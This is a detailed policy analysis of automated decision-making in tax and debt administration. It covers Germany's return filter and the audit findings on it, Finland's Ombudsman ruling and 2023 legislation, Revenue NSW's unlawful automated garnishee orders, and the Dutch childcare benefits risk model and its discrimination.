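German tax offices assessed 16.7% of income tax returns without an official in 2024, according to *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (Bundesregierung, 2025), the federal government's answer to questions from the Left Party in parliament. Officials took some part in the other assessments, about five out of six. The OECD's count of tax authorities that automate assessments includes any authority that issues them automatically when a return meets its criteria, however few returns do, so it doesn't show how often officials are involved.

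The federal government doesn't publish rates for individual states, because it may do so only with their consent. Baden-Württemberg publishes its own in *Leistungsbilanz 2024* (Finanzministerium Baden-Württemberg, 2025). The Bund der Steuerzahler asked all the state finance ministries for their rates and received them from every state except North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous. The rates ranged from just under 20% to almost 28%.

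| Income tax returns assessed without an official | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (Bundesregierung) | 12.9% | 14.3% | 16.7% |
| Baden-Württemberg (Finanzministerium Baden-Württemberg) | 12.61% | 12.88% | 15.93% |
| Average of the states that replied (Bund der Steuerzahler) | not given | 20.5% | almost 22% |

The association and the governments must be counting different things, because Baden-Württemberg reported 15.93% for 2024 and no state in the association's survey is that low. The survey covers returns for the 2023 tax year that taxpayers filed by the end of 2024. The official rates probably cover all the returns that offices processed during 2024, including late returns and those for earlier years, which are more likely to need an official. The automated share is rising by either measure. Bremen's rate rose most in the survey, by almost seven percentage points, while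 Saxony-Anhalt's fell slightly.

Staff shortages give tax offices a practical reason to automate more. They had the equivalent of about 96,900 full-time staff in 2024, around 700 fewer than in 2022, and almost 6,900 posts were vacant.

### What auditors found

In its *Bericht nach § 99 der Bundeshaushaltsordnung über den Vollzug der Steuergesetze* (2012), Germany's federal audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof, examined how tax offices handled employees' returns. Every state already used a filter for these returns, based mainly on value limits. Because the filter only compared numbers, it often couldn't determine whether an expense was of a legally deductible kind. For example, it could detect a €500 claim for a painter, but not whether the painter had worked in the taxpayer's home.

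The auditors looked at work expenses that the filter had classed as low-risk and the software had accepted. Between 34% and 100% of the cases contained implausible claims, depending on the type of expense. Tax offices granted 80% to 90% of claims for the tax reductions on household help and tradespeople without checking whether the taxpayer qualified. The audit office concluded that the tax offices were failing their legal duty to follow up unclear or contradictory statements.

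Officials also made mistakes in 36% to 68% of the cases the filter sent them, depending on which of the five most common work expenses was involved, so sending a return to an official did not guarantee a correct result. These figures don't show whether people or software did better, because officials received the riskier returns and an inconsistent claim isn't always wrong.

The two kinds of error could also reinforce each other. The filter compared each new figure with the one accepted the year before, as if that earlier figure had been checked. If a hurried official had accepted Yilmaz's €6,200 without asking for receipts, the same claim would have looked normal the following year.

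The federal auditors still considered a filter suitable in principle for employees' returns. They recommended simpler tax law and forms on which taxpayers state whether they meet the conditions for a deduction. Until then, they wanted a person to look over claims whose plausibility the software couldn't check.

The 2016 reform made random checks a legal requirement, but Rhineland-Palatinate's auditors found that officials weren't carrying them out properly. They examined 488 randomly selected assessments at four tax offices and found defects in 293 of them, or 60%. Some were outright errors, and in others the official hadn't looked into the facts enough. Officials made further enquiries in only one case in five, and often skipped checks as simple as the distance to work, even when the taxpayer's figure was doubtful. They checked the random cases no more thoroughly than ordinary ones. The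 auditors noted similar findings by their counterparts in Bavaria and Berlin.

Most of the money was uncollected tax. Officials had set the tax more than €184,000 too low in some of the assessments and almost €9,000 too high in others. But these audits concentrated on the state's revenue, and people who miss a deduction they are entitled to are harder to find, because the return may contain no sign of it.

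The review of the filter depends heavily on the results of random checks, so poor checks distort it too. Suppose officials examine 1,000 random returns that the filter would have passed, and 200 of them contain errors. If the officials find only 40, the filter appears to miss errors in 4% of returns when the real figure is 20%. A working group of the federal and state governments may then see no need to change the rules. The data were also unreliable because, in almost 40% of the cases the auditors examined, the office had not recorded the taxpayer's original entries correctly.

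The state's tax office replied that officials had handled most of these cases before it trained them in random checks, and that they were now correcting more returns. It did not accept that its analyses were inadequate. The auditors wanted heads of section to approve the random cases as well, but the tax office refused because this did not fit the approval system that the federal and state governments were planning.

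Bavaria took longer to respond. The state's audit office (ORH) reported in 2022 that the filter still had defects more than ten years after its introduction, according to its 2025 follow-up, *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer*. The auditors also criticised the risk classes into which the system sorted taxpayers, and wanted the ministry to stop using the model until it had shown that the model was worth the cost.

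The finance ministry rejected the idea of special teams to check the quality of random cases, arguing that other states had no evidence that such teams helped. The auditors pointed out that only North Rhine-Westphalia had such teams. In 2024 the ministry reported further training. It also said that a proposal to compare two of the risk classes had been approved and that specialists were examining whether it was feasible. In June 2025 the audit office said the ministry had largely met its concerns, but gave no new error rate. Whether officials now check random cases better remains unknown.

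It is also uncertain whether the German filter uses machine learning. The University of Antwerp says that a machine-learning model predicts the risk in each return. The auditors, who examined the system directly, describe a programmed filter with value limits and rules that working groups adjust. Their account is more convincing for the years it covers, though parts of the system may have changed since. Section 88(5) refers only to automated systems and would allow either kind.

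### Why the filter's criteria are secret

The Fiscal Code forbids authorities to publish details of their risk filters if this could endanger equal and lawful taxation. If people knew that the filter ignored work expenses up to €3,000, some would claim €2,990 whatever they had spent, and honest taxpayers would bear more of the cost of public services. The federal auditors' findings make this a serious concern, because people can easily exploit a fixed limit once they know it.

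Random checks could not prevent this by themselves. Suppose a taxpayer knows the limit and saves €200 in tax by inventing expenses just below it. If the office draws 2% of returns at random, her claim will go unchecked 98 times out of 100. Even if officials always discovered false claims in the returns they checked, the fine would have to exceed €9,800, 49 times what she gained, for her to lose money on average. The evidence from Rhineland-Palatinate suggests that officials would often miss such claims.

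Secrecy also has drawbacks. In comments on the draft law, the German services union ver.di noted that the authorities would keep secret both the checking parameters and the instructions on which cases to check. People outside the administration therefore can't tell whether the filter stops some groups' returns more often than others', or whether a criterion reflects a real risk or just an old habit.

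As with credit scores, an authority can explain one result without disclosing the whole filter. Daly suggests doing this by letter when an authority opens a fraud audit. The authority could similarly write to Yilmaz that the jump from €2,500 to €6,200 prompted its questions, without revealing how large a jump the filter lets through. But telling Weber that his expenses were too low to check would help him cheat next year.

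There is a strong case for keeping the filter's thresholds secret, but a weak one for withholding its results. The code prohibits publication only if it could endanger equal taxation, and audit offices have published error rates for years without disclosing the thresholds. Tax authorities could do the same and also report how often officials change the returns that the filter stops, and whether this differs between groups of taxpayers. The secrecy rule also doesn't explain why the federal government withholds the automation rates of individual states, since knowing that a state automates 16% of its assessments would help nobody evade tax.

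### The Finnish Ombudsman's decision

Finland automated tax assessments before it had an adequate law to govern them. In November 2019, the Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman, Maija Sakslin, decided that the Finnish Tax Administration's automated decision-making did not meet constitutional requirements. The Ombudsman and the deputies check whether authorities obey the law. They can criticise an authority and recommend changes but cannot annul a tax bill, so existing assessments stayed valid and the automation continued.

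Part of Sakslin's reasoning was that the law did not authorise and regulate automated decisions precisely enough, although the Tax Administration had general powers to assess tax. The Finnish constitution requires every exercise of public power to have a basis in an Act of Parliament. Acts must also guarantee good administration, including the right to be heard and to receive a reasoned decision. The general rules on good administration are based on the assumption that an official considers the case, and they don't cover how to protect a taxpayer when no official does.

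Sakslin also considered personal accountability. Under section 118 of the constitution, officials are responsible for the lawfulness of their official actions, and anyone whose rights they violate can ask for their punishment and for damages. These rules assume that an identifiable person acted. If an official wrongly added €2,000 to Holt's income, Holt would know whose decision to challenge. If software did it, the responsible person might be the one who wrote the rule, the manager who approved it or whoever supplied the data. Sakslin concluded that legislation had to make clear who is responsible for automated decisions.

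Under the decision, even a system that calculated every bill correctly would have needed a proper statute and people accountable for it. The outcome therefore did not depend on whether the software made more mistakes than officials.

### What the 2023 legislation allows

The Ministry of Justice then prepared rules for the whole public administration, which took effect on 1 May 2023 as part of the Administrative Procedure Act and the Act on Information Management in Public Administration. An authority may let software decide a case if it has determined in advance that nothing in cases of that kind requires individual consideration. Software may also finish a case after an official has assessed the parts that require such consideration.

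Under these rules, software could assess a Finnish employee whose salary matches the employer's report. In a case like Holt's, the authority could write a rule that sends any disagreement with a website's figure to an official. Once the official had accepted the refunds, the software could calculate the tax and issue the assessment, but it could not decide whether she had been careless.

The Finnish legislation requires software to follow processing rules that people have written in advance on the basis of the law, so machine learning cannot make the decision. A model that estimated from past cases whether Holt's refunds were genuine could not be used to make it, however accurate the model was. German law contains no such restriction.

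Authorities can still use machine learning before a decision, for example to suggest whom to audit, because the legislation covers only decisions that close a case without a person checking and approving them. The University of Antwerp reported in 2022 that the Finnish Tax Administration used machine learning to sort individual taxpayers by risk. Managers had introduced the system on their own authority, without a specific legal basis. The 2023 rules don't clearly provide one, since choosing someone for an audit does not close a case.

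To deal with accountability, the legislation requires authorities to document each automated process, monitor its quality and assign responsibility for it. They must also formally decide to introduce the process, publish that decision, and tell taxpayers when software has decided their case. Officials are therefore answerable for the rules and for the decision to use them, even though none has seen the individual return. This works well when a bad rule causes the error, as in Holt's case. It is less clear who is responsible when the rules are sound but a single figure is wrong.

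An authority may generally automate a decision about an individual only if that person can ask the authority to reconsider it free of charge, unless the decision grants what the person requested. Staff must decide these objections. Finnish taxpayers have no statutory free-text field that takes a return out of automated processing, but they have much more time than German taxpayers to notice a mistake. They usually have three years to object to an income tax assessment, compared with one month in Germany.

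### The Finnish Tax Administration's AI principles

Under the Finnish Tax Administration's published principles for using AI, people monitor AI and the authority talks openly about it. The authority also says that AI "can never make decisions independently" and that a human must always make the final decision. But its definition of AI includes rule-based software, which the 2023 legislation allows to decide cases without a human. The authority may have meant only the AI systems on its own list, but a taxpayer who read the statement would reasonably expect a person to have decided her assessment.

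One of the listed systems is also hard to reconcile with the principle because, in practice, a machine-learning model decides which tips about suspected tax evasion go no further. The authority receives thousands of these tips every year, and the model identifies low-risk ones that the authority can close without further action. The model learns from tips officials have already dealt with and predicts what an official would decide. Officials regularly check its accuracy and step in if necessary, so they are on the loop rather than in it. Closing a tip imposes nothing on the person it concerns, and the main risk is that the authority ignores real tax evasion.

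Savings targets will probably increase the pressure to automate. Pikkarainen (2026), a programme director at the authority, says in the presentation *AI in Finnish Tax Administration* that operating costs must fall by 18% by 2028 and that AI is essential to this. The authority hopes to make manual decision-making more efficient, among other tasks. It is also developing AI to analyse objections and draft the decision letters.

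A draft is compatible with a rule that people must decide objections, as long as the official actually decides. It could even improve the decision by citing a document that the taxpayer attached and an overworked official would have missed. But if the draft accepted the website's figure and the official only checked the wording, Holt would be no better off than if software had rejected her objection on its own. Pikkarainen says that AI may support human decision-making but never replace it. The authority could check whether AI is replacing it by counting how often officials change the outcome a draft proposes, rather than just its wording.

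### Trust in the Finnish tax system

Most Finns trust their tax authority. The Finnish Tax Administration's *A positive attitude toward taxes and a general disapproval* (2025) reports a telephone survey of 1,000 people in September and October 2025. In the survey, 81% rated the reliability of the authority's work as high, 86% said they could trust that their own assessment was correct, and 66% thought that the authority worked and prepared its decisions transparently. At least 20% therefore trusted their assessment without saying that the authority was transparent.

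This makes it unlikely that automation has destroyed trust in Finnish taxation, but it doesn't show that automation created that trust. The published results include no question about automation, and many respondents may not have known whether software or an official had assessed them. The authority has run such surveys since 2013 and reports that attitudes have barely changed. If automation had a large effect on trust, attitudes would probably have changed more as the authority automated more, unless something else cancelled out the effect.

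Trust could also make automation easier, because people who already trust the tax authority resist it less and may be more willing to accept a bill that nobody has checked. Trust and automation may also have a common cause. Reliable data from employers and banks make returns easier for software to assess, and make assessments more accurate whether software or staff issue them. In the same survey, 93% of respondents considered paying taxes an important civic duty, probably more because of their upbringing and public services than because of software.

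The authority reported only one improvement, a 5% rise in transparency, which it credits to its work on customer experience. If 5% means five percentage points, and the earlier survey was the same size, the rise is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce. If it means 5% of the previous figure, or about three points, the rise could well be due to chance.

Trust is also poor evidence that a system is lawful or accurate. In 2019, taxpayers could fully trust their assessments without knowing that the law behind them was inadequate. A taxpayer who has never compared her assessment with her records cannot know whether it is correct.

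To measure the effect of automation itself, researchers would need to compare similar taxpayers whose returns went to software or to an official for reasons unrelated to their circumstances. Germany comes close to this by randomly sending some ordinary returns to officials, so a survey could ask people like Weber and Brandt how much they trust their assessments. Even then, Brandt might trust hers less because it arrived later and cost her €198.

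## Australia: taking money from bank accounts without a human decision

Revenue NSW collects taxes and unpaid fines, such as those for speeding or parking, for the Australian state of New South Wales. From January 2016 to March 2019, its software ordered banks to hand over money from people's accounts for unpaid fines, and no official decided whether to issue the orders. The law gave this power to officials and did not mention software, and the state's Ombudsman later found the practice unlawful. The case mainly concerns fines, but collecting tax raises the same problem, and the Australian Taxation Office can also take money from accounts without going to court.

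### How the software issued the orders

A garnishee order requires someone who owes money to a debtor, such as a bank or an employer, to pay it to the creditor instead. At one time only courts could make these orders, but Revenue NSW has been able to make its own for unpaid fines since 1998, according to the NSW Ombudsman's *Revenue NSW* (2024). Before making an order, Revenue NSW must send at least three notices, and the state's transport agency must restrict the debtor's driving licence or vehicle registration where possible. Revenue NSW does not have to warn the debtor again before taking the money.

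Staff originally issued the orders by hand. The NSW Ombudsman's *Annexure A* (2021) describes the system that replaced this manual process. A database held the debtors' records, and a separate program applied more than 130 rules to choose the next step against each person. The program could select people for a bank order only if they owed at least A$20, were between 18 and 70, and had not contacted the office in the previous 14 days. Every night, the software sent the four largest banks a file of names, birth dates, addresses and amounts. The program that selected debtors only followed rules that staff had written, although the news site Information Age called the system AI-powered.

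Revenue NSW issued 6,905 garnishee orders in the year to June 2011 and more than 1.6 million in the year to June 2019. Smith, Gillespie and colleagues report in *How to Demonstrate Trustworthy Use of AI in Public Services* (2026) that only about 2% of the automated orders succeeded. The software often lacked the name of a debtor's bank, so it sent orders to one bank after another. The 1.6 million orders covered 237,548 people, an average of nearly seven orders each.

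Garnishee orders brought in A$10.1 million in 2012–13, before the office automated them, and A$11.5 million in 2019–20, when it sent banks over a million orders. By then the office was leaving part of each balance in the account, and it suspended the system for the last three months of that year because of the pandemic. Even so, revenue grew far less than the number of orders. The rules favoured bank orders partly because they cost almost nothing to send.

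### What happened to the debtors

The Ombudsman received 38 complaints about garnishee orders that needed action in 2011–12 and 220 in 2014–15. Many complainants accepted that they owed the fine but complained because the order had emptied their account. Some found out at a supermarket checkout or when they couldn't pay for a bus or train home. Some had no income except welfare payments. Revenue NSW offered a A$100 refund for hardship, but its policy did not recognise financial hardship as a reason to return more. Some complainants said staff suggested borrowing from relatives.

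Federal law protects welfare payments received in the previous four weeks, minus whatever the person has withdrawn in that time. If someone received A$1,000 in welfare payments and withdrew A$300, the remaining A$700 is protected. Revenue NSW left banks to apply this rule and did not check whether they had. Banks also sometimes took money from the wrong person, such as someone with the same full name as the debtor.

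The complainants didn't know that software had issued the orders, according to the Ombudsman, Paul Miller, quoted in Information Age. Their complaints are therefore weak evidence about whether people object to automation itself. An official might not have prevented the harm, because the office didn't know how much money was in an account when it sent an order. Someone reading the file could have seen an earlier request for help, but not that the debtor had A$90 left until payday.

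### Three repairs

Revenue NSW's first fix, from August 2016, was to tell banks to leave at least A$447.70 in each account, an amount that has since risen with inflation. If a debtor owed A$400 and had A$600 in the bank, the order could now take only A$152.30. The software could try the same bank again after 14 days, so the rule often spread the payment out rather than cancelling it. Requests for refunds fell from 1,963 in 2015–16 to 870 the following year. The office also reduced its fees and told staff to consider the circumstances of each person who asked for a refund, which probably contributed to the fall. Some people still complain that their bank ignored the minimum.

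In September 2018, the office added a machine-learning model to find people likely to be vulnerable, for example because of homelessness, mental illness, addiction or severe poverty. The model compares debtors with about 60,000 people the office already knew were vulnerable, using details such as age, debts, past payment plans and whether they live in public housing. If it estimates at least a 35% chance that someone is vulnerable, the software removes them from the list for garnishee orders. A caseworker can then offer a payment plan, cancel the debt or arrange an alternative such as drug treatment. In November 2018, the model led to the removal of about 2,800 people, who together owed up to A$27 million.

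Revenue NSW reported that the model was 96% accurate, but this figure is hard to interpret because it doesn't show how many vulnerable people the model misses, which matters more. The 60,000 people known to be vulnerable made up 1.5% of the office's four million customer records. In a sample with the same proportion, a model that classed nobody as vulnerable would be 98.5% accurate and protect no one.

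A vulnerable person whom the model misses stays on the list and can still lose her money. Smith and colleagues argue that the model's mistakes cannot disadvantage anyone because it can only stop an order, but this is true only of people it wrongly classes as vulnerable. Caseworkers contact the people the model flags, so they are unlikely to discover someone it missed until she complains. People who have never asked for help may be the hardest to find, because the office learned who was vulnerable largely when debtors or their advocates came forward.

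The third repair, in March 2019, put an official between the software and the banks. Each day, the official received a summary of the proposed orders with a green or red light for each rule. If all the lights were green, the official approved the whole list. The list for 23 March 2020 had 7,386 people on it.

The lights mostly repeated checks the software had already made when it chose the debtors, so they were almost always green. A red light usually meant that someone had made a programming mistake or that the two sets of rules didn't match. The summary could therefore reveal a fault in the system, but it gave the official little reason to treat any one debtor differently.

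### Why full automation was unlawful

In December 2018, the Ombudsman suggested that Revenue NSW get legal advice on whether it could automate the orders. Revenue NSW added the approval step instead. The Ombudsman then asked two barristers for an opinion. They concluded in 2020 that full automation had been unlawful and that the new step had not resolved every legal doubt. He published their opinion in November 2021. The New Daily (2021) reported that NSW Labor, then in opposition, called the system "Robodebt 2.0", after a notorious federal scheme for recovering welfare payments.

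Under the state's Fines Act, the head of Revenue NSW, or an official with delegated power, "may" make a garnishee order only if "satisfied" that the law authorises enforcement. The barristers reasoned that only a person can be satisfied of something. The software could correctly establish that 21 days had passed and that the fine was still unpaid, but that did not mean an official was satisfied, as the Act required. No official had exercised the power to choose this form of enforcement either.

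The barristers and the state's Solicitor General, its senior legal adviser, disagreed about how much choice the official had. The Act says that enforcement "is to be taken" once its conditions are met, but it offers three methods: a garnishee order, seizing property and a charge on land. The barristers thought that an official had to choose between them, while the Solicitor General saw no duty to consider the other two before making a garnishee order. Both agreed that an official had to consider whether the conditions for enforcement were met, so full automation was unlawful on either view.

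Miller made formal findings in April 2024. They distinguish three versions of the system.

| Period | Who issued the orders | Finding on unpaid fines |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to March 2019 | Software, with no human decision | Contrary to law |
| March 2019 to March 2022 | An official, who approved a list after seeing a summary | Wrong, but legality left open |
| From March 2022 | An official, who also had to confirm having read and understood the summary | No adverse finding |

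For part of this time, the office also used the system to collect other debts to the state, such as ambulance bills, and Miller made similar findings about those. The state government accepted his recommendations, according to Government News.

### Whether an official can decide 7,386 cases at once

If an official needed five minutes to read each debtor's file, reviewing 1.6 million orders would take about 133,000 hours, or a year's work for about 80 full-time staff at 1,650 hours each. The list of 7,386 people would take one official 77 eight-hour days. An official who approved it in an hour would have about half a second for each person. That may be enough time to check that the software ran properly, but not to consider anyone's circumstances.

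The barristers and the Solicitor General nevertheless agreed that an official could lawfully approve these orders in batches. The law generally required some form of enforcement by this stage, officials didn't have to ask for the debtor's views, and many debtors were alike in every legally relevant respect. An official could therefore reason about those debtors together. But the official still had to do that reasoning, and both sets of lawyers said that approving a list merely because the lights were green would be unlawful.

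The barristers and the Solicitor General disagreed about the files that nobody read. The barristers thought officials could leave a file unread only after considering what kind of information it contained and reasonably concluding that it would make no difference. The Solicitor General found no such requirement in the Act, and no limit on the size of a batch. But he warned that a court might find it "artificial" to suppose that someone could think about thousands of debtors at once.

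The Solicitor General also argued that Parliament could not have meant officials to compare enforcement methods for every debtor, because there would be too many decisions. The NSW Ombudsman pointed out that this could be circular. Parliament passed the Act in 1996, when no office could have issued over a million orders a year. If the software created the volume, the volume is not evidence that Parliament meant to excuse officials from judging each case.

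Individual review may also cost less than employing 80 staff. The orders concerned 237,548 people, so reading each person's file once a year would take about 12 staff. If each cost A$120,000 a year, the total would be about an eighth of what the orders brought in during 2019–20. The best time for a review would be after a bank had found money in an account but before it paid. At a 2% success rate, about 32,000 cases a year would reach that point, which is less than two people's work. The system left no time for such a review, because the bank paid as soon as it found the money.

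Revenue NSW instead improved the summary. By March 2022, it explained each light, set out the legal conditions and reminded officials that they could choose another form of enforcement. Officials also had to tick a box confirming that they had read and understood the summary. The Solicitor General considered this version lawful, and Miller accepted his opinion, partly because a state agency can reasonably rely on it.

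For the three years before that, Miller had no evidence of what the officials were thinking when they approved the lists. Revenue NSW insisted that the officials understood their task and made real decisions. Miller could not rule this out, so he did not find the orders unlawful, but he criticised the poor records.

A rule that requires human judgement protects people much less if they have to prove that nobody exercised any. Under the newer system, a debtor who went to court would have to prove that the official had not thought about the decision, and the ticked box would count against her. By contrast, when Uber told a Dutch court that employees had reviewed its decisions about drivers, the company had to show that their involvement was real. The Australian debtor would also gain little by winning, since she would still owe the fine.

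### Pintarich and the letter nobody had read

The barristers also cited a tax case, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Mr Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office income tax and interest. In December 2014, after discussions about the debt, the office sent him a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, which it said included the interest. After he paid, the office told him that he still owed interest, because nobody had decided to cancel it. An officer had entered details into a system that produced the letter from a template, and had not seen the finished version before it went out.

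The Federal Court had to decide whether the letter was a decision to cancel the interest. Two of the three judges, Moshinsky and Derrington, held that it was not. In their view, a decision generally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process, and an outward act that expresses that conclusion. The letter was an outward act, but no official had reached the conclusion it expressed, so Pintarich could not rely on it.

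Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal meaning of "decision" must reflect how authorities actually make decisions, which now sometimes involves no human thought. Someone who receives an official letter cannot know how the office produced it. If an authority can disown a letter because nobody thought about it, the person who relied on it suffers for the authority's choice to automate.

The majority's rule prevents a tax authority from losing money it is legally owed because someone chose the wrong template. The rule works best when the letter is a mistake in a process that people otherwise control. It is harder to defend when an authority sends thousands of letters that it never intended staff to read before they go out, because the lack of human review is then normal practice rather than an exception. The High Court refused to hear an appeal, so the majority's view stands.

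The absence of a mental process helped the tax office keep its claim against Pintarich but made Revenue NSW's orders unlawful. A legislature can avoid the problem by treating a computer's output as an official's decision, as Australian social security law does. This makes clear who is legally responsible, but it doesn't mean anyone has considered the person's circumstances.

### What the study of Revenue NSW concluded

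Smith and colleagues present Revenue NSW as an example of trustworthy government use of AI. By AI they mean the model that finds vulnerable people, not the rule-based program that selected debtors. They interviewed developers, managers, the responsible minister, regulators and people representing affected citizens' interests, and compared their accounts with documents. The case was one of eight in a larger project with over 100 interviews.

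They conclude that people should keep real discretion over decisions with serious consequences, and that oversight without any reasoning is not enough. They warn that having a human in the loop can create a false sense of security if that person can't intervene in time or relies too much on the software. They accept that software may work without human oversight for low-risk uses.

Under the arrangement praised in the study, the model can take someone off the list immediately, and staff can review this later, but an official must approve any order to take money before it is issued. This puts human effort where a mistake does most harm, provided that the official gives the approval some thought. According to the study, Revenue NSW concluded that oversight without a human decision was legal but morally "wrong". The Ombudsman, however, left open whether the 2019–2022 system was legal, and used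 "wrong" to mean poor administration.

The study has no interviews with debtors, because the researchers could not identify them for privacy reasons, and it did not measure public trust directly. The people who ran the project had reasons to remember it favourably, and the researchers chose the case partly because it had been well received. The researchers also rely on an 87% fall in complaints, which matches the drop from 220 in 2014–15 to 28 in 2019–20. But complaints had already fallen to 96 by June 2018, before the model existed, so about two-thirds of the improvement must have had other causes. The most likely one is the protected minimum balance.

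For contrast, the study uses Robodebt, the federal scheme that began in 2016 and demanded money from people who had received welfare benefits. Its software took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then received benefits for six months while she earned nothing. The software would treat her as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those on benefits, and calculate that the government had overpaid her. She would then have to prove that she didn't owe the money. The government abandoned the scheme in 2020 and promised to repay 470,000 debts.

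Smith and colleagues point out that Robodebt's managers claimed that staff could use their discretion but instructed them to accept the software's calculations. They contrast Robodebt's aim of raising money, crude design and disregard for critics with Revenue NSW's efforts to protect people and consult widely. But they compare Robodebt with the model that repaired the NSW system. Before that repair, between 2016 and 2019, Revenue NSW's software also took money unlawfully and hurt vulnerable people. The main difference was that most of the NSW debtors did owe the fines.

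The study also credits Revenue NSW with seeking legal advice. According to the NSW Ombudsman, Revenue NSW had obtained none by November 2019 and did not get written advice until early 2022, after the Ombudsman had published his own legal advice. The study therefore gives outside pressure too little credit.

### Director penalty notices and federal law

The November 2026 dispute over more than 84,000 director penalty notices from the Australian Taxation Office raises a similar question. The office must send a director this notice and wait 21 days before it can recover the company's unpaid tax or pension contributions from her. Software can calculate the debt, but someone has to decide whether and when to pursue a particular director.

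The number of notices doesn't show that they were issued without human review. Reviewing 84,000 notices at five minutes each would take 7,000 hours, or a year's work for just over four full-time staff. Even at an hour each, the work would need only about 51 staff. The office could therefore have had officials consider every notice, so it is reasonable to ask whether it did.

The office's denial that it uses AI for compliance decisions leaves that question open. Revenue NSW could truthfully have said the same in 2017, when rule-based software chose whose money to take. Santhebennur also reported that Jeremy Hirschhorn, a second commissioner at the tax office, had told a parliamentary committee that the office had used what people would describe as AI "for decades", but not for data matching. He was answering questions about letters on unpaid pension contributions that had allegedly relied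 on wrong data.

Australia's federal law has moved towards more disclosure. In 2023, the royal commission on Robodebt recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, and the Attorney-General's Department consulted the public on one from November 2024 to January 2025. Parliament separately amended the Privacy Act in 2024. From 10 December 2026, federal agencies must state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions about people they leave to computer programs or base substantially on a program's work. They must also list the kinds of personal information the programs use. If software chooses which directors receive penalty notices, the tax office will probably have to disclose this. However, the amendment does not give directors a right to have an official reconsider the notice.

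## The Netherlands: fraud checks in which human reviewers did not protect families

From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax administration used a machine-learning model to choose which childcare benefit applications its staff should check. Staff made every decision on whether a family qualified, but the administration still wrongly demanded money back from tens of thousands of parents, sometimes for several years of childcare at once. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Officials issued the demands and had begun to do so before the model existed, though many accounts blame an algorithm.

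### Why the tax administration paid for childcare

Dutch parents who work can claim a benefit that covers part of their childcare costs, and parents with lower incomes get more. The tax administration already held everyone's income data, so in the mid-2000s the legislature gave it the job of paying this benefit, along with others for rent and health insurance. Its benefits department, Toeslagen, paid an advance each month based on the parent's estimates. After the year ended, it worked out the final amount and claimed back any excess.

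Suppose Amal Idrissi, an invented single mother who works as a cleaner, has a childminder who costs €12,000 a year. The benefit covers €11,000, and she has to pay the other €1,000. She has bank records for €700 of this, but paid the remaining €300 in cash and has no receipt.

Idrissi can't afford to pay €11,000 and wait a year for the state to refund it, so she needs the advance. But advances also let fraudsters disappear before anyone checks their claims. In 2013, journalists revealed that a gang had registered Bulgarians at Dutch addresses to collect benefits in their names. Politicians demanded tougher checks, and the government listed the risk model among its measures against organised benefit fraud.

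### How the model chose applications

From April 2013 to November 2019, the model ran every month shortly before Toeslagen paid out rent and childcare benefits. It used the data in each draft decision to score how likely the decision was to contain an error. Toeslagen sent the decisions with the highest scores to staff and held back the payment until an official had dealt with the case. A high score did not always lead to a check, because Toeslagen left out people it had checked recently and those with a pending objection.

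The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes the model in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) as a self-learning algorithm with dozens of indicators, including the applicant's number of children. From March 2016 to October 2018, the indicators also included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Toeslagen had added this indicator because of what it found in earlier checks. If Idrissi were not Dutch and also matched other indicators, she would be more likely to be checked than a Dutch mother in the same position.

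The regulator found this discriminatory because Toeslagen had no objective justification for the distinction. It also found that Toeslagen had kept records of Dutch applicants' second nationalities without needing them and had used nationality to investigate organised fraud. It fined the finance minister €2.75 million for the three violations. Officials also discriminated without the model. If some people with links to a country came under suspicion, staff searched by hand for every applicant with that nationality, according to EDRi's *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*.

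Removing nationality did not make the model neutral. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) points out that a seemingly harmless feature such as a postcode can stand in for nationality or ethnicity if the two are correlated. The selected applicants also differed from others in income and family situation. According to the *Overzicht van de analyse op de uitkomsten van het risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, only 23% of them had a partner, compared with 86% of the comparison group, and their average welfare payment was €1,172, compared with €123. This doesn't prove that the model predicted errors badly, because single parents on low incomes receive larger benefits and their circumstances may change more often. But even an accurate model would have sent most of the checks, and the payment delays that came with them, to the people least able to wait for the money.

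According to EDRi, an official who received Idrissi's application had to review it by hand but got no information about why its score was high. The official could ask her for contracts, invoices and bank statements, but did not know whether the score reflected her income, her childcare hours or her nationality, and so could not answer if she asked what she had done wrong.

In Germany, the risk filter directs officials to a particular entry in a return, so they may miss errors elsewhere. Dutch officials, by contrast, received a high score with no reason for it. They had to look through the whole file, and a year of invoices and payments offers many chances to find something missing. According to the trade publisher Nextens, the national audit office found a similar weakness in a model for Dutch income tax returns, which gave no concrete indication of where the error was. A model for VAT refunds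 worked better and helped the administration find 17% more errors. Neither model looked for mistakes that had cost the taxpayer money.

### The fraud blacklist

The tax administration also kept a blacklist called FSV (Fraude Signalering Voorziening, or fraud signalling facility) from November 2013 to February 2020. In a second *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2022), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens counted more than 540,000 entries about over 270,000 people, including hundreds of children. Some of the people listed had committed fraud, but others were included because of a suspicion or a request for information about them from another government body.

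FSV was a shared record and did not score anyone. Staff consulted it when they assessed tax returns and benefit applications, decided whether to penalise people with unpaid debts, and built risk models. A colleague's old suspicion could therefore influence both a model and the official who reviewed its results.

A suspicion could stay in FSV even after an official had checked the person's tax return and found nothing wrong. Suppose a filter stopped Idrissi's return, a member of staff entered her in FSV, and an official then cleared the return. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021) found that the departments for individuals and small businesses generally did not report such results back to FSV, so the next official to look her up would still see the suspicion.

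The regulator fined the minister €3.7 million over FSV in April 2022, its highest fine up to that time, according to its statement in PONT Data&Privacy's *Boete Belastingdienst voor zwarte lijst FSV*. The EDPB's English summary, *Tax Administration fined for fraud 'black list'*, divides the fine among six violations. The largest part, €1 million, was for having no legal basis for the list. Another €750,000 was for incorrect and outdated information, and €450,000 was for waiting more than a year to ask the administration's own privacy supervisor for advice. By early 2022, about 200,000 people had received a letter saying they had been on the list, but only about half had learned why.

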